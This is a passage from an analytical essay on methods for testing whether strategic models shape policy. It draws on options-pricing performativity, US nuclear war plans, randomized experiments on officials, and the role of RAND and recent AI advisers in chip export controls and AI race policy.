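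MacKenzie argues that traders can't simply have been learning the correct way to price options, because the formula's fit with market prices broke down after 1987 and never recovered. He accepts that the formula could not have been arbitrary. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave half the proper price, traders who sold options at that price would have lost money, and the formula would not have lasted. A defender could answer that traders had learned to allow for crashes, but that would mean the formula had been leaving something out all along. MacKenzie also cites research finding that the skew is too large for the risk of extreme price movements to explain fully.

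Traders' use of the formula could have influenced prices even if the formula was accurate. If it was accurate enough for them to profit from it, their trading could have moved prices toward its values sooner than they would otherwise have gone.

Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, objects that the model never became self-fulfilling, and takes the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world had never fitted the theory behind the formula. He is right about share prices. Spreading brings option prices into line with each other but does not stop share prices from jumping, so the assumption that they follow a random walk without large jumps could have been false even in the years when option prices fitted the formula closely. The objection does not refute MacKenzie's narrower claim about option prices. A similar distinction applies to nuclear strategy, because one government can do what a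 model recommends while its rival behaves in ways the model rules out.

The crash may also have been a case of counterperformativity. In the 1980s, many large investors bought a service called portfolio insurance, which used the reasoning behind the formula to limit their losses. It required them to sell more as prices fell, and those sales could push prices down further. Hayne Leland, who had devised the technique, reported that on the day of the crash his firm's trader warned that making all the required sales would drive prices to zero. Nobody has established how much these sales contributed to the crash. If they contributed a lot, using the model helped cause an event that was practically impossible under the model's assumptions.

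### What plays the part of the price?

Applying the test to nuclear strategy requires a quantity that governments set repeatedly and whose value the theory predicts. Assured destruction nearly provides one. Enthoven and Smith published the Pentagon's estimate that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Doubling to 800 would raise these figures to only 39% and 77%. A government that cared only about this kind of damage should therefore stop adding weapons once it is confident of delivering several hundred.

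But the estimate counts warheads that arrive, so to work out how many missiles to buy, analysts have to assume how many would survive a Soviet attack, launch properly and get past any defences. These assumptions play the same part as volatility in the Black-Scholes formula. Some degree of pessimism would justify almost any force, as Kaysen suspected when he pointed out that the case for McNamara's missiles required six things to go wrong at once. In Chicago, Rubinstein could check whether many options on the same share, each giving an independent reading of volatility, agreed with one another, but a defence secretary buys only one force, which leaves no other reading to compare with his pessimism.

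The investigator could compare several kinds of behaviour with the theory instead:

| Behaviour | What assured destruction implies | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the force | Stop adding weapons once enough would survive to meet the standard | Held Minutemen at 1,000, but put more warheads on its missiles from 1970 |
| Accuracy of missiles | Little need to improve it, since cities are large targets | Kept improving it |
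| Defence of cities | Leave them undefended | Approved a limited defence in 1967, then accepted tight limits by treaty in 1972 |
| War plans | Threaten cities, and leave the enemy's retaliatory forces alone | Kept Soviet nuclear forces among the main targets |

Each row has its own complications. Engineers try to improve accuracy whatever the strategy, and missile defences were expensive and might not have worked. War plans are the most direct measure because they contain the instructions crews would have followed.

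### Declared policy and the war plans

The test needs a baseline from before assured destruction. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg showed that the Strategic Air Command had great freedom to choose targets in the 1950s, and that its target list grew as American intelligence found more of them. In 1960 the armed services combined their plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP).

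In September 1961 General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Kennedy on the nuclear war plan then in force. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the declassified briefing in 1987. The plan was essentially one enormous attack on nuclear forces, command centres and cities in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Its several versions differed mainly in how many bombers and missiles would be ready to launch. Lemnitzer doubted that the Soviets could tell an attack on military targets alone from an attack on everything.

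By then the RAND strategists had briefed McNamara on striking Soviet forces while sparing cities. In March 1961 he had asked for a new doctrine that would allow controlled responses and pauses for negotiation. The next plan, in force from 1962, separated targets into groups so that a president could attack Soviet nuclear forces and hold back the attack on cities.

Here the war plan did move toward the RAND model. The change came after the model, and historians can trace the link through McNamara's instructions. The main rival explanation is that any new president would want more than one option, and Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, had already criticised the first plan as excessive. But the RAND model may still help explain why the new plan separated cities from military targets, since planners could instead have given Kennedy smaller versions of the same mixed attack.

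Assured destruction had no comparable effect. It became McNamara's main argument in 1963, and over the following years he increasingly used it in public to explain American strategy. If it had also governed the war plan, Soviet missile sites and bomber bases should have become less important targets. But when officers briefed President Nixon in January 1969, the plan still had separate tasks for destroying the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets, and cities and industry. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later complained that it was immoral for a president's only option to be killing 80 million people. In 1974 Nixon ordered planners to prepare smaller and more selective attacks, which took American plans further from the idea that nuclear weapons were useful only for threatening cities.

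Desmond Ball's *Targeting for Strategic Deterrence* (1983) traces how American planners went on aiming at a wide range of military targets across several administrations, while presidents and defence secretaries changed how they described the strategy. In the later 1960s, the war plan was closer to the RAND model, which McNamara had stopped promoting publicly, than to assured destruction. An investigator who measured convergence from speeches would have wrongly concluded that the plan had moved away from the RAND model.

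McNamara's defenders reasonably reply that he meant assured destruction as a standard for deciding how many weapons to buy, not where to aim them. If so, investigators should look for its influence in the size of the force rather than in the war plan. But McNamara had chosen roughly the number of missiles he wanted before the standard appeared. The war plans don't contradict a rule of thumb for budgets, but they do contradict the broader theory of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side should threaten the other's retaliatory forces.

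Expected deaths would be a misleading measure here. Many Soviet military targets were near cities, and fallout would have spread far beyond the targets, so even an attack aimed at missiles and bases could have killed tens of millions of people. The death toll could have looked like assured destruction whatever the planners had intended.

### Why the test is weaker outside markets

Nuclear strategy lacks the pressure that pushed option prices toward the formula. Traders could profit by correcting a mispriced option, often within the day. A general who ignores deterrence theory faces no comparable penalty, and unless there is a war he may never find out whether he was wrong. Budgets and rival services put some pressure on him, but not toward the theory in particular.

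There are also very few nuclear powers, and only two, the United States and the Soviet Union, built very large forces. One leader's temperament could explain much of the difference between those two, whereas a single eccentric trader would have had little effect on Rubinstein's averages.

Investigators also have too few measurements. Kaysen compared three annual missile plans, one of the better series available, but three plans drawn up under one defence secretary can't show a trend, and they record what the secretary proposed rather than what the armed forces did.

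Secrecy makes this worse. Traders could buy Black's sheets, but Lemnitzer's briefing appeared in print only 26 years after he gave it, and the government still withholds many details of the plans. An investigator who knows only a few of the yearly versions may miss the one that first changed a target category, and so be unable to tell whether the change came before or after officials encountered the model.

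Strategic models also often recommend what a sensible rival would do anyway. Deterrence theory predicts that nuclear powers will protect their weapons against surprise attack, and both superpowers did put missiles in underground silos and submarines. But officers who remembered Pearl Harbor or the German invasion of 1941 would have seen the need without the theory, so the match between prediction and behaviour is weak evidence that the theory influenced them.

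Using a model can make the world less like the model, an effect called counterperformativity. MacKenzie and Bamford describe a deliberate case at the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees every trade on the American options exchanges. It adopted a risk model in which extreme price movements are fairly likely. Under a model that treated them as very rare, traders would have had to make sudden large deposits after a shock, which could have made the shock worse. Deterrence planners likewise assume that the enemy might launch a surprise attack, and build forces to prevent one. If no attack comes, deterrence may have worked, or the enemy may never have considered attacking, so deterrence theory's most important prediction is the hardest to use as evidence.

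### When a convergence test could succeed

A strategic model's influence is easier to test when the model predicts behaviour that would be unlikely without it. Leaving cities undefended is therefore a better test case than protecting missiles, which states might do anyway. The investigator should decide on the prediction and how to measure it before looking at the results, so that she can't choose whichever version of the theory fits.

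She also needs several measurements from before and after adoption, and evidence of how the model entered the work. In Chicago, the formula reached the trading floor through Black's sheets. The equivalent in a defence ministry might be a planning manual or a program that calculates damage, and staff could use either without knowing the theory behind it.

It's best to measure something people have little reason to manipulate. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies published the models they used to rate packages of loans, and banks used those models to find the riskiest loans that would still earn a high rating. MacKenzie and Bamford report that some of the resulting securities defaulted at around a hundred times the rate one agency had assumed. Arms limits create a similar incentive. An investigator who counted only American missiles would conclude that the build-up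 stopped in the late 1960s and miss the extra warheads.

The most useful addition is a comparison group that faced the same situation without using the model. Suppose the gap between what governments do and what the model predicts falls from 30% to 5% among those that adopted the model, and from 30% to 20% among those that did not. Investigators can then credit the model with at most 15 of the 25 points. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that the non-adopters did not react to the adopters. Nuclear rivals do react to each other, as Soviet preparations for limited American strikes showed.

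The smaller nuclear powers offer a rough comparison of this kind. British planners worked closely with the Americans and knew their theories well. French strategists developed their own arguments for an independent force. Chinese leaders had little contact with American strategists during the 1960s and 1970s. All three nevertheless built small forces meant mainly for retaliation. China had at most a few hundred warheads until its build-up in the 2020s, and for many years it had only about twenty missiles that could reach all of the United States.

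China therefore stayed closer to the theory's advice about diminishing returns than the United States did, although American strategists had far less access to Chinese leaders. Poverty and technical limits explain some of this. In a 2010 article, the political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros also emphasised the beliefs of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who thought that a few weapons able to survive and strike back would be enough to deter an attack. If leaders can reach the model's conclusion through their own beliefs, then a match between another government's forces and the model is weak evidence that the model influenced that government. The same problem would arise in testing the AI race model, since competing developers might cut safety work without having heard of the model.

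## Experiments that compare exposed and unexposed officials

China differed from the United States in much more than its contact with American strategists, so it is a weak comparison group. An experimenter avoids this problem by choosing at random which officials hear an argument. If she randomly splits several hundred officials in half, the two halves will be about equally inclined to agree with the argument beforehand and will face much the same circumstances. The unexposed half then shows what the exposed half would have done without the argument, which is what she needs to know under the counterfactual definition of influence. Unlike process tracing, random assignment guards against selection and common cause even when she has not thought of every form they might take.

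To compare exposed and unexposed officials, a researcher needs many officials who face similar decisions. Their exposure to a model must not depend on whether they already agreed with its argument, and the exposed officials must not pass that argument on to the others.

### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, and their mayors control many local policies. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments there with a national association of municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021).

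In the first experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the results of a randomly chosen study in exchange for lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average officials gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimate roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of officials did not change their estimate. On average, officials did not favour results that confirmed their earlier opinion. However, a mayor probably has less at stake in an estimate of test scores than a general has in a doctrine.

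The second experiment measured effects on policy. Before a 2016 convention, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors received no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

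Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest, so comparing them directly with the other mayors would have reintroduced selection bias. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and attributed the whole difference to the mayors who attended. An effect of 10.3 points on attenders is equivalent to about 4 points across all invited mayors.

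This also gives a rough estimate for any single mayor. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have sent reminders at the control group's rate, about 42% of them sent reminders, and about a quarter of those did so because of the session. An investigator who knows only that a mayor attended and then adopted the policy should therefore put the probability of influence at about 0.25.

The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to about 21 points. The mayors may also have responded to hearing that such letters existed, or to a recommendation from a trusted source, rather than to the evidence. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and they also acknowledge that reminder letters are unusually cheap and uncontroversial.

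### Economics lessons for federal judges

A strategist usually offers officials a general way of reasoning, whose influence is harder to test than that of a single finding. The closest test involves a two-week economics course for American federal judges, which the legal scholar Henry Manne's centre ran from 1976 with funding largely from business and conservative foundations. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared judges' rulings before and after the course with those of colleagues who took it in other years.

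The course was oversubscribed until the late 1980s and admitted judges in order of application rather than by lottery, so a judge who had recently become more receptive to economics could not be sure of attending that year. A judge's party did not predict when they attended, although older judges tended to go earlier. Courts also assign cases to judges roughly at random, so trained and untrained judges heard similar cases.

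| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions, early years of the course | Up by about half a standard deviation |
| Votes against federal labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points |
| Prison sentences in criminal cases | Up about 6 percentage points |
| Statistical language in appeal opinions | No increase |

The last row suggests conceptual use, meaning that judges took on the ideas of economics more than its techniques. The sentencing result relates to the economic theory of crime, which is a theory of deterrence. Gary Becker's 1968 version holds that the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, should outweigh the gain from the crime. His approach could favour fines over prison, but the trained judges sent more people to prison. Federal judges had limited power to impose fines, so this doesn't prove that they misunderstood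 the theory. Still, a model can influence decisions without moving them in the direction its author would recommend, so an investigator who looked only for Becker's conclusions could have missed the effect.

Some of the findings are less secure than others. In several versions of the analysis, votes on regulation were already shifting in the three years before judges attended, which would happen if judges who were becoming more conservative chose to enrol. The effect on language disappears when the comparison includes judges who never attended. The design can't measure long-run effects, because the judges used for comparison eventually took the course too. Judges who attended also stayed at a beachside hotel, received later mailings and made new contacts, so the economics teaching may not account for the whole effect.

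### Why cities ignore results that worked

Officials often don't act on the result of a test, even when they commissioned it and understood the result. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice for unpaid fines. A consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, had worked with the cities and given them the results. The cities adopted the new version after 27% of the trials.

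The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 25% of the versions that had performed worse than the alternative and 30% of those with a clear benefit. But the adoption rate was 67% (14 of 21) when the trial had modified a letter that the city already sent, compared with 12% (6 of 52) when it had created a new one. The gap persisted within individual cities, and was much larger than the 11 percentage points that researchers and staff had predicted. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, since nobody had the job of sending the new letters once the trial ended.

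Every city in this study had seen its own results, so the study compares findings rather than exposed and unexposed officials. It still suggests caution in interpreting a failure to act, because an official may accept a model completely and change nothing if no existing procedure can put it into effect. A model that changes a figure in a document officials must write every year, as McNamara's missile plans were, is probably easier to act on than one that requires a new agency.

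### Experiments on security decisions

Researchers have varied the situation that officials or players face, but nobody appears to have randomly assigned serving officials to learn deterrence theory and then tracked their decisions.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of the same question. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) ran one on fewer than 100 current and former members of the Israeli parliament. They varied whether a foreign leader had made a public threat, which would be embarrassing to abandon, or had paid to mobilise troops. Both actions made the legislators think the leader was more resolved, as theories of signalling predict. How much the actions persuaded them depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

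Wargames let researchers watch groups argue. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of an invented nuclear state in a crisis over disputed territory. They randomly gave each team a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both, or neither.

Schneider and colleagues found that vulnerable teams were inclined to let lower commanders or automatic systems launch weapons, which makes an accident more likely. These teams did not immediately rush to use their weapons first, although many scholars had predicted that a government afraid of losing control of its weapons would be tempted to. The teams that could hack their rival were the most aggressive and were more willing to attack its nuclear forces.

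These experiments can't show that a theory influenced anyone, because the researchers didn't vary what the players knew about theory. But they can improve an investigator's estimate of what officials would do without the theory, if the players haven't studied it. Researchers should therefore record what each player already knows about it.

### One president, one decision

Researchers can randomise almost nothing in grand strategy. Kennedy either read Schelling's paper in July 1961 or he did not, and there is no otherwise identical president to compare him with. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, an experimental wargaming study, quotes the British defence official Michael Quinlan as saying that "we have no empirical data beyond 1945" about how events unfold once somebody uses nuclear weapons.

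Even a perfect experiment on a few governments would usually fail to show whether a model influenced them. Suppose eight comparable governments are deciding whether to adopt the same policy, and a lottery exposes four of them to a model. There are 70 ways to choose four governments from eight, so if the model has no effect and four governments adopt the policy, the chance that they are exactly the four exposed ones is 1 in 70. That result would be convincing, but if three exposed governments and one unexposed one adopt the policy, a split at least that favourable would arise by luck 24% of the time. With eight governments, the result meets the usual 5% standard only if all four exposed governments adopt the policy and none of the others do.

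The probability of a perfect split depends on how strongly the model affects the decision:

| Chance of adopting without the model | Chance of adopting with the model | Probability that the experiment detects the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 3% |
| 20% | 80% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 43% |

A model that doubled the chance of a policy from 30% to 60% would be very influential, but this experiment would fail to detect its effect 97% of the time. The investigator would need about 80 governments for an 80% chance of detecting it, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Counting several decisions by the same government, such as McNamara's successive missile plans, adds little statistical power.

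Some theories are also too well known for this kind of experiment, because almost every official has already been exposed to them. Avey and Desch found hardly any security officials who had not heard of mutual assured destruction. Formal models of an AI race are much less familiar, so researchers would still find officials who don't know them.

### Designs for race arguments

One experiment has already tested a race argument on legislators. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email American state legislators about AI policy. According to the abstract, they contacted more than 7,300 offices and randomly varied whether the message contained a story, expert information or only background on the organisation. Compared with the background message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

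According to the account reposted by The Living Library, one of the stories was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so these results are about exposure, the lowest rung of the ladder. They also show no special advantage for the race rationale, since messages about economics and ethics attracted equal interest. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this held regardless of party.

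A randomized briefing could measure recommendations instead of clicks. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, set a precedent by randomly assigning state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. For race arguments, an investigator might recruit 400 legislative and agency staff and divide them into four equal groups:

- One hears the race rationale.
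- One hears the results of Armstrong and colleagues' model, including the danger of publishing every laboratory's capabilities.
- One receives the same policy advice as the second group, without the model.
- One hears a briefing on an unrelated subject.

All of them would then write a memo on the same draft AI rule, and readers who did not know which group each writer was in would score the memos. The third group matters because the Brazilian mayors may have followed advice rather than evidence. With 100 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share recommending a given policy.

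Staggered training would show whether an effect lasts. If a course on AI strategy has more applicants than places, the organisers could draw lots for this year's intake and admit everyone else the next year. The investigator would compare the two groups' work until the second group attends. As with the judges, she would then lose her comparison group. She should also have the course record any contacts and job offers it leads to, because these can affect officials' careers even if the course doesn't change their beliefs.

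In a scenario experiment, teams could act as the leaders of an AI developer that must decide whether to delay a release for safety tests, with a rival either two months or two years behind. Half the teams in each condition would first learn the race model. Suppose that 20% of untaught teams skip the tests when the rival is far behind and 50% do so when it is close. If taught teams behave the same way, the rival's distance affects the decision and the model does not. If 70% of taught teams skip the tests when the rival is close, the model has influenced them toward recklessness, and if 30% do, toward caution.

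Such a game needs many people, because the members of a team decide together and count as one observation. Schneider told The Record that she generally uses groups of four to six. Putting 40 teams of five in each of the four conditions would require 800 people.

### Objections

The ethical problem is greatest when the experiment succeeds in influencing officials, because those who hear only one side of a contested argument may then make worse decisions for people who never agreed to take part. The judges' course shows this is possible, since its sponsors had an interest in regulation and judges ruled against regulators more often afterwards. An investigator can reduce the risk by using draft rules that nobody will enact, presenting the opposing case afterwards and naming her funders. But if she tells officials in advance exactly what she is testing, some will write what they think she wants.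 Emailing legislators without telling them about the experiment avoids that problem, but it uses public employees' time without their consent.

Withholding a briefing is harder to defend when the information might prevent a mistake. Staggered training partly answers this, because everyone receives it eventually.

Officials also talk to each other. In Brazil, tax staff as well as the mayors who had attended came to estimate more accurately how well the letters worked. Within a single ministry, the argument would soon spread to the comparison group and make the effect of exposure look smaller than it was. Assigning whole offices instead of individuals reduces this spread but leaves fewer units to compare.

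Scenarios may not resemble real decisions closely enough. Schneider and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling's recollection that players came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". But they note that researchers still debate how realistic games are, and no player risks losing an election or a city.

Access is the main practical obstacle. Agencies are unlikely to let outsiders assign briefings by lottery or read classified memos. State legislators and junior staff are much easier to recruit, but they don't decide how fast national AI programmes move.

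## People who carry ideas into government

Advisers may be one of the main ways in which strategic models reach a decision, but governments don't choose senior advisers at random, which makes their influence hard to measure. Someone can learn a model at a think tank, university or company, take a government job, and use the model to draft options for a minister, who may choose one without hearing where it came from. A former official who worked under Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Statecraft, a newsletter about government, that making policy in the White House comes down to questions such as "Who is in the room?"

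The competing explanation is selection, in which case the adviser is only doing what the minister would otherwise have told someone else to do. Both explanations can be true of the same adviser, because a minister may choose her for her general views and then learn the details from her.

### Telling influence from selection

An investigator can start by comparing the date an adviser took up his post with the date the policy changed. If the policy changed first, his work in the post did not cause the change, though he may have argued for it from outside. A change after he arrived is weak evidence of his influence, since a minister who has decided on a new policy will also appoint people to carry it out.

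The evidence of influence is stronger if the adviser brought a specific number, option or procedure that his old colleagues had worked out and his new office lacked than if policy merely changed soon after he arrived. A minister's sympathies explain the direction of a policy much better than its details. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial probability of influence is 0.3. If policy changes soon after the arrival of 90% of influential advisers and 60% of the others, seeing such a change raises the probability only to 0.39. If a procedure from the adviser's earlier work turns up in 40% of the influential cases and 5% of the others, finding one raises it from 0.3 to 0.77.

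An adviser's departure is most informative about the adviser's influence when the minister stays. If the policy soon lapses, the adviser was probably keeping it going. If it survives, either it has become routine in the office or the minister wanted it all along. When an election removes both, what happens to the policy reveals very little about the adviser.

The investigator should also look at similar offices that had no such adviser. If those offices made the same decision, all the offices were probably responding to the same situation.

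### RAND in McNamara's Pentagon

Several RAND researchers went to work for Robert McNamara in 1961. Charles Hitch, who had headed RAND's economics division for thirteen years, according to INFORMS's *RAND Slideshow*, became the assistant secretary in charge of the budget. Alain Enthoven worked under him and later ran the systems analysis office. Henry Rowen joined the international security staff, and William Kaufmann and Daniel Ellsberg advised as consultants.

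They brought two methods, systems analysis and program budgeting. In systems analysis, an analyst states an objective, lists ways of meeting it, and estimates what each would cost and achieve. McNamara, for example, compared a wing of B-52s with 250 Minutemen. Program budgeting arranges spending so that officials can make such comparisons. Earlier Pentagon budgets had grouped costs by service and by type of expense, such as pay or construction, which kept the Navy's missile submarines apart from the Air Force's missiles. Hitch put both into one program for nuclear retaliation and projected its costs several years ahead.

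Both methods were specific and existed before their users reached the Pentagon. According to *RAND Corporation*, a history in the journal *Operations Research*, RAND began developing systems analysis in its first decade, 1948–57. Hitch and his colleague Roland McKean published a book on the economics of defence in 1960, and the Pentagon used program budgeting for the budget it prepared in late 1961. Hitch left in 1965 and McNamara in 1968, but later secretaries kept a modified form of the system for decades. Civilian departments had no similar group of analysts. Most did not adopt program budgeting until President Johnson ordered them to in 1965, and the Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971.

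Selection also played a part. McNamara had managed by statistics in the wartime Army Air Forces and at the Ford Motor Company, and he would probably have imposed some kind of central control without RAND's help. But Hitch had a system ready, so he probably influenced how and when the reform happened. Time's *Top Hand at Rand*, published when RAND chose Rowen as its next president, similarly credited former RAND staff with "catalyzing" McNamara's management changes.

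The evidence of influence is weaker for RAND's theories of nuclear bargaining. Kaufmann and others argued that the United States should at first spare Soviet cities, so that Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American ones. The theory's supporters were well placed. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned website and therefore a weak source, McNamara gave the first project on his list, on nuclear policy, to Paul Nitze, who passed it to Rowen, who passed it to Ellsberg, with Kaufmann advising. The 1962 war plan did separate cities from military targets. But McNamara soon played the theory down, and by late 1963 he was basing his arguments on assured destruction, although Hitch, Enthoven and Rowen still worked for him.

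So the theory lost its place while the people who had brought it into government were still there. Their method lasted longer, since McNamara's staff kept comparing missile forces by cost and damage whichever doctrine he used to defend them. Li (2016) found that Kaufmann served under seven defense secretaries, who held quite different views of nuclear strategy, so his presence alone can't explain any one doctrine.

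An adviser's old employer is also a poor guide to what he will do in office. The Air Force paid for much of RAND's work, yet former RAND staff helped McNamara refuse the Air Force the bombers and missiles it wanted. Johnson's critical essay *A Litany of Horrors* describes RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, as loyal to the Air Force and hostile to McNamara's analysts, the "whiz kids".

### Two groups of AI advisers

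Several of President Biden's AI advisers came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up. President Trump's came mainly from technology companies and investment firms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes both groups. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND. The article criticises both groups, but it lists the investments and donations of Trump's circle in much more detail than the grants behind Biden's advisers. It is therefore a better source on who worked where than on which group had more influence.

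Three sources describe the careers of Biden's advisers: CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra* (2026) and CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript of an interview with Ben Buchanan. RAND's *Leadership* page still listed Matheny as president in July 2026, and Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026) still listed Kratsios under his White House title in November.

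| Adviser | Earlier work | Government post | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET, member of the AI commission | White House technology policy, until 2022 | President of RAND |
| Tarun Chhabra | Earlier government posts, Brookings, CSET | Technology coordinator, National Security Council, 2021–25 | Head of national security policy at Anthropic, an AI developer |
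| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor, CSET | National Security Council, then White House AI adviser | Left government when Biden did |
| David Sacks | PayPal executive, technology investor | White House AI and crypto "czar", until March 2026 | Co-chair of the president's science and technology council |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI adviser, until June 2026 | Starting an AI policy institution |
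| Michael Kratsios | First Trump administration, then Scale AI | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Still in post |

### The Biden advisers

The policy most often credited to the CSET group is the October 2022 limit on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the group had instructions to begin work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. Somebody senior therefore wanted such controls before these advisers had settled into their posts, which is evidence that they were selected for views their superiors already held. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan dates the work to 2021, after he and a few colleagues had joined the White House staff. Both accounts can be accurate, and neither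 rules out that CSET's reports had already persuaded the people who gave the instructions.

The case for influence on the details is stronger. Chhabra, Buchanan and their colleague Saif Khan had co-written CSET reports calling for tighter control of chips and equipment, and the commission had recommended export controls in its 2021 report. But the legal means of restricting foreign-made goods came from an existing, little-known rule, which the first Trump administration had turned against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission before joining the Biden administration, told The Wire China that his colleagues saw a chokepoint in the supply chain and that Trump's officials had shown the tools to exploit it already existed.

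Offices without CSET alumni had also favoured restrictions. Trump's first administration had blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands not to sell it the best equipment. When the Commerce Department proposed a looser limit on chips in 2023, three other agencies joined the White House in rejecting it. But Chhabra had worked to bring those agencies together, so their agreement was not fully independent of his influence.

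Matheny left the White House in mid-2022, after Biden had approved the controls but before they took effect, so the controls did not depend on his staying. Chhabra and Buchanan left at the same time as Biden, so Trump's later loosening of the controls is weak evidence of how much either of them mattered. Former officials blame the loosening partly on the loss of specialists. One said it was like trying to "build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists", but people who helped build a policy have a reason to think it needed them.

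It is less clear whether the group also brought in a theory of an AI race. Buchanan describes the controls as justified "independent of AGI considerations", where AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra recalls that language models were "a big focus" in 2022, but that people most easily understood the chips' use in nuclear modelling. When he gave the interview, he worked for Anthropic, which supports the controls. On this evidence, the advisers probably influenced the design and timing of the controls more than the decision to restrict China.

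### RAND's second round

Matheny went straight from the White House to the presidency of RAND (RAND, 2022). Rowen had made a similar move in the 1960s. Matheny's priorities included making democracies more competitive and preventing technological disaster (RAND, *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'*, 2022). By 2026, RAND had a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). Matheny may have changed RAND's direction, or its trustees may have chosen him because they already wanted that work.

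Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft the reporting requirements for powerful AI systems in Biden's executive order on AI, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Help with drafting is better evidence of influence than a staff move, because successive versions of the text can show who introduced a requirement. But the White House had chosen to work with RAND, and might have written similar rules with another adviser. Open Philanthropy may have used the grants to steer RAND's research, or it may have paid for research that Matheny had already planned.

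### The Trump advisers

Trump's AI policy also began before his advisers took office. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order, five months before Trump named David Sacks his AI and crypto czar, and Trump revoked the order on his first day. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) describes Sacks as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley. Trump chose an ally, as Biden's team had done, though Sacks may have influenced him as a donor before the election. Sacks has credited the president, saying in a remark quoted by Transformer that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind the order.

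Kratsios had already served in Trump's first White House, which may explain his appointment better than his time at Scale AI does. Donovan (2026) reports in a critical article, *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, that Kratsios argued in an October interview for a larger private role in science. A former technology executive might well believe this, but so might most people a Republican president would consider for the job.

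The most specific idea associated with the group is that America wins if the world uses its chips and software. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credits Krishnan with shaping the 2025 AI Action Plan, which promotes the export of American technology. The idea also matches the president's August 2025 decision to lift his own ban on selling China one of Nvidia's chips. According to Phenomenal World (2025), when the government asked for comments in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware. But Sacks was in office when the administration imposed the ban and when it lifted it, so his presence alone can't explain the change. Nvidia's chief executive had meanwhile been making his case to Trump directly.

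Sacks and Krishnan left while Trump remained, so their departures are more informative than those of Chhabra and Buchanan. In October 2026, after both had left, Trump put Jay Clayton, a lawyer and the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". Clayton came from a different background than the two investors but also used the race rationale, which suggests that it did not depend on them.

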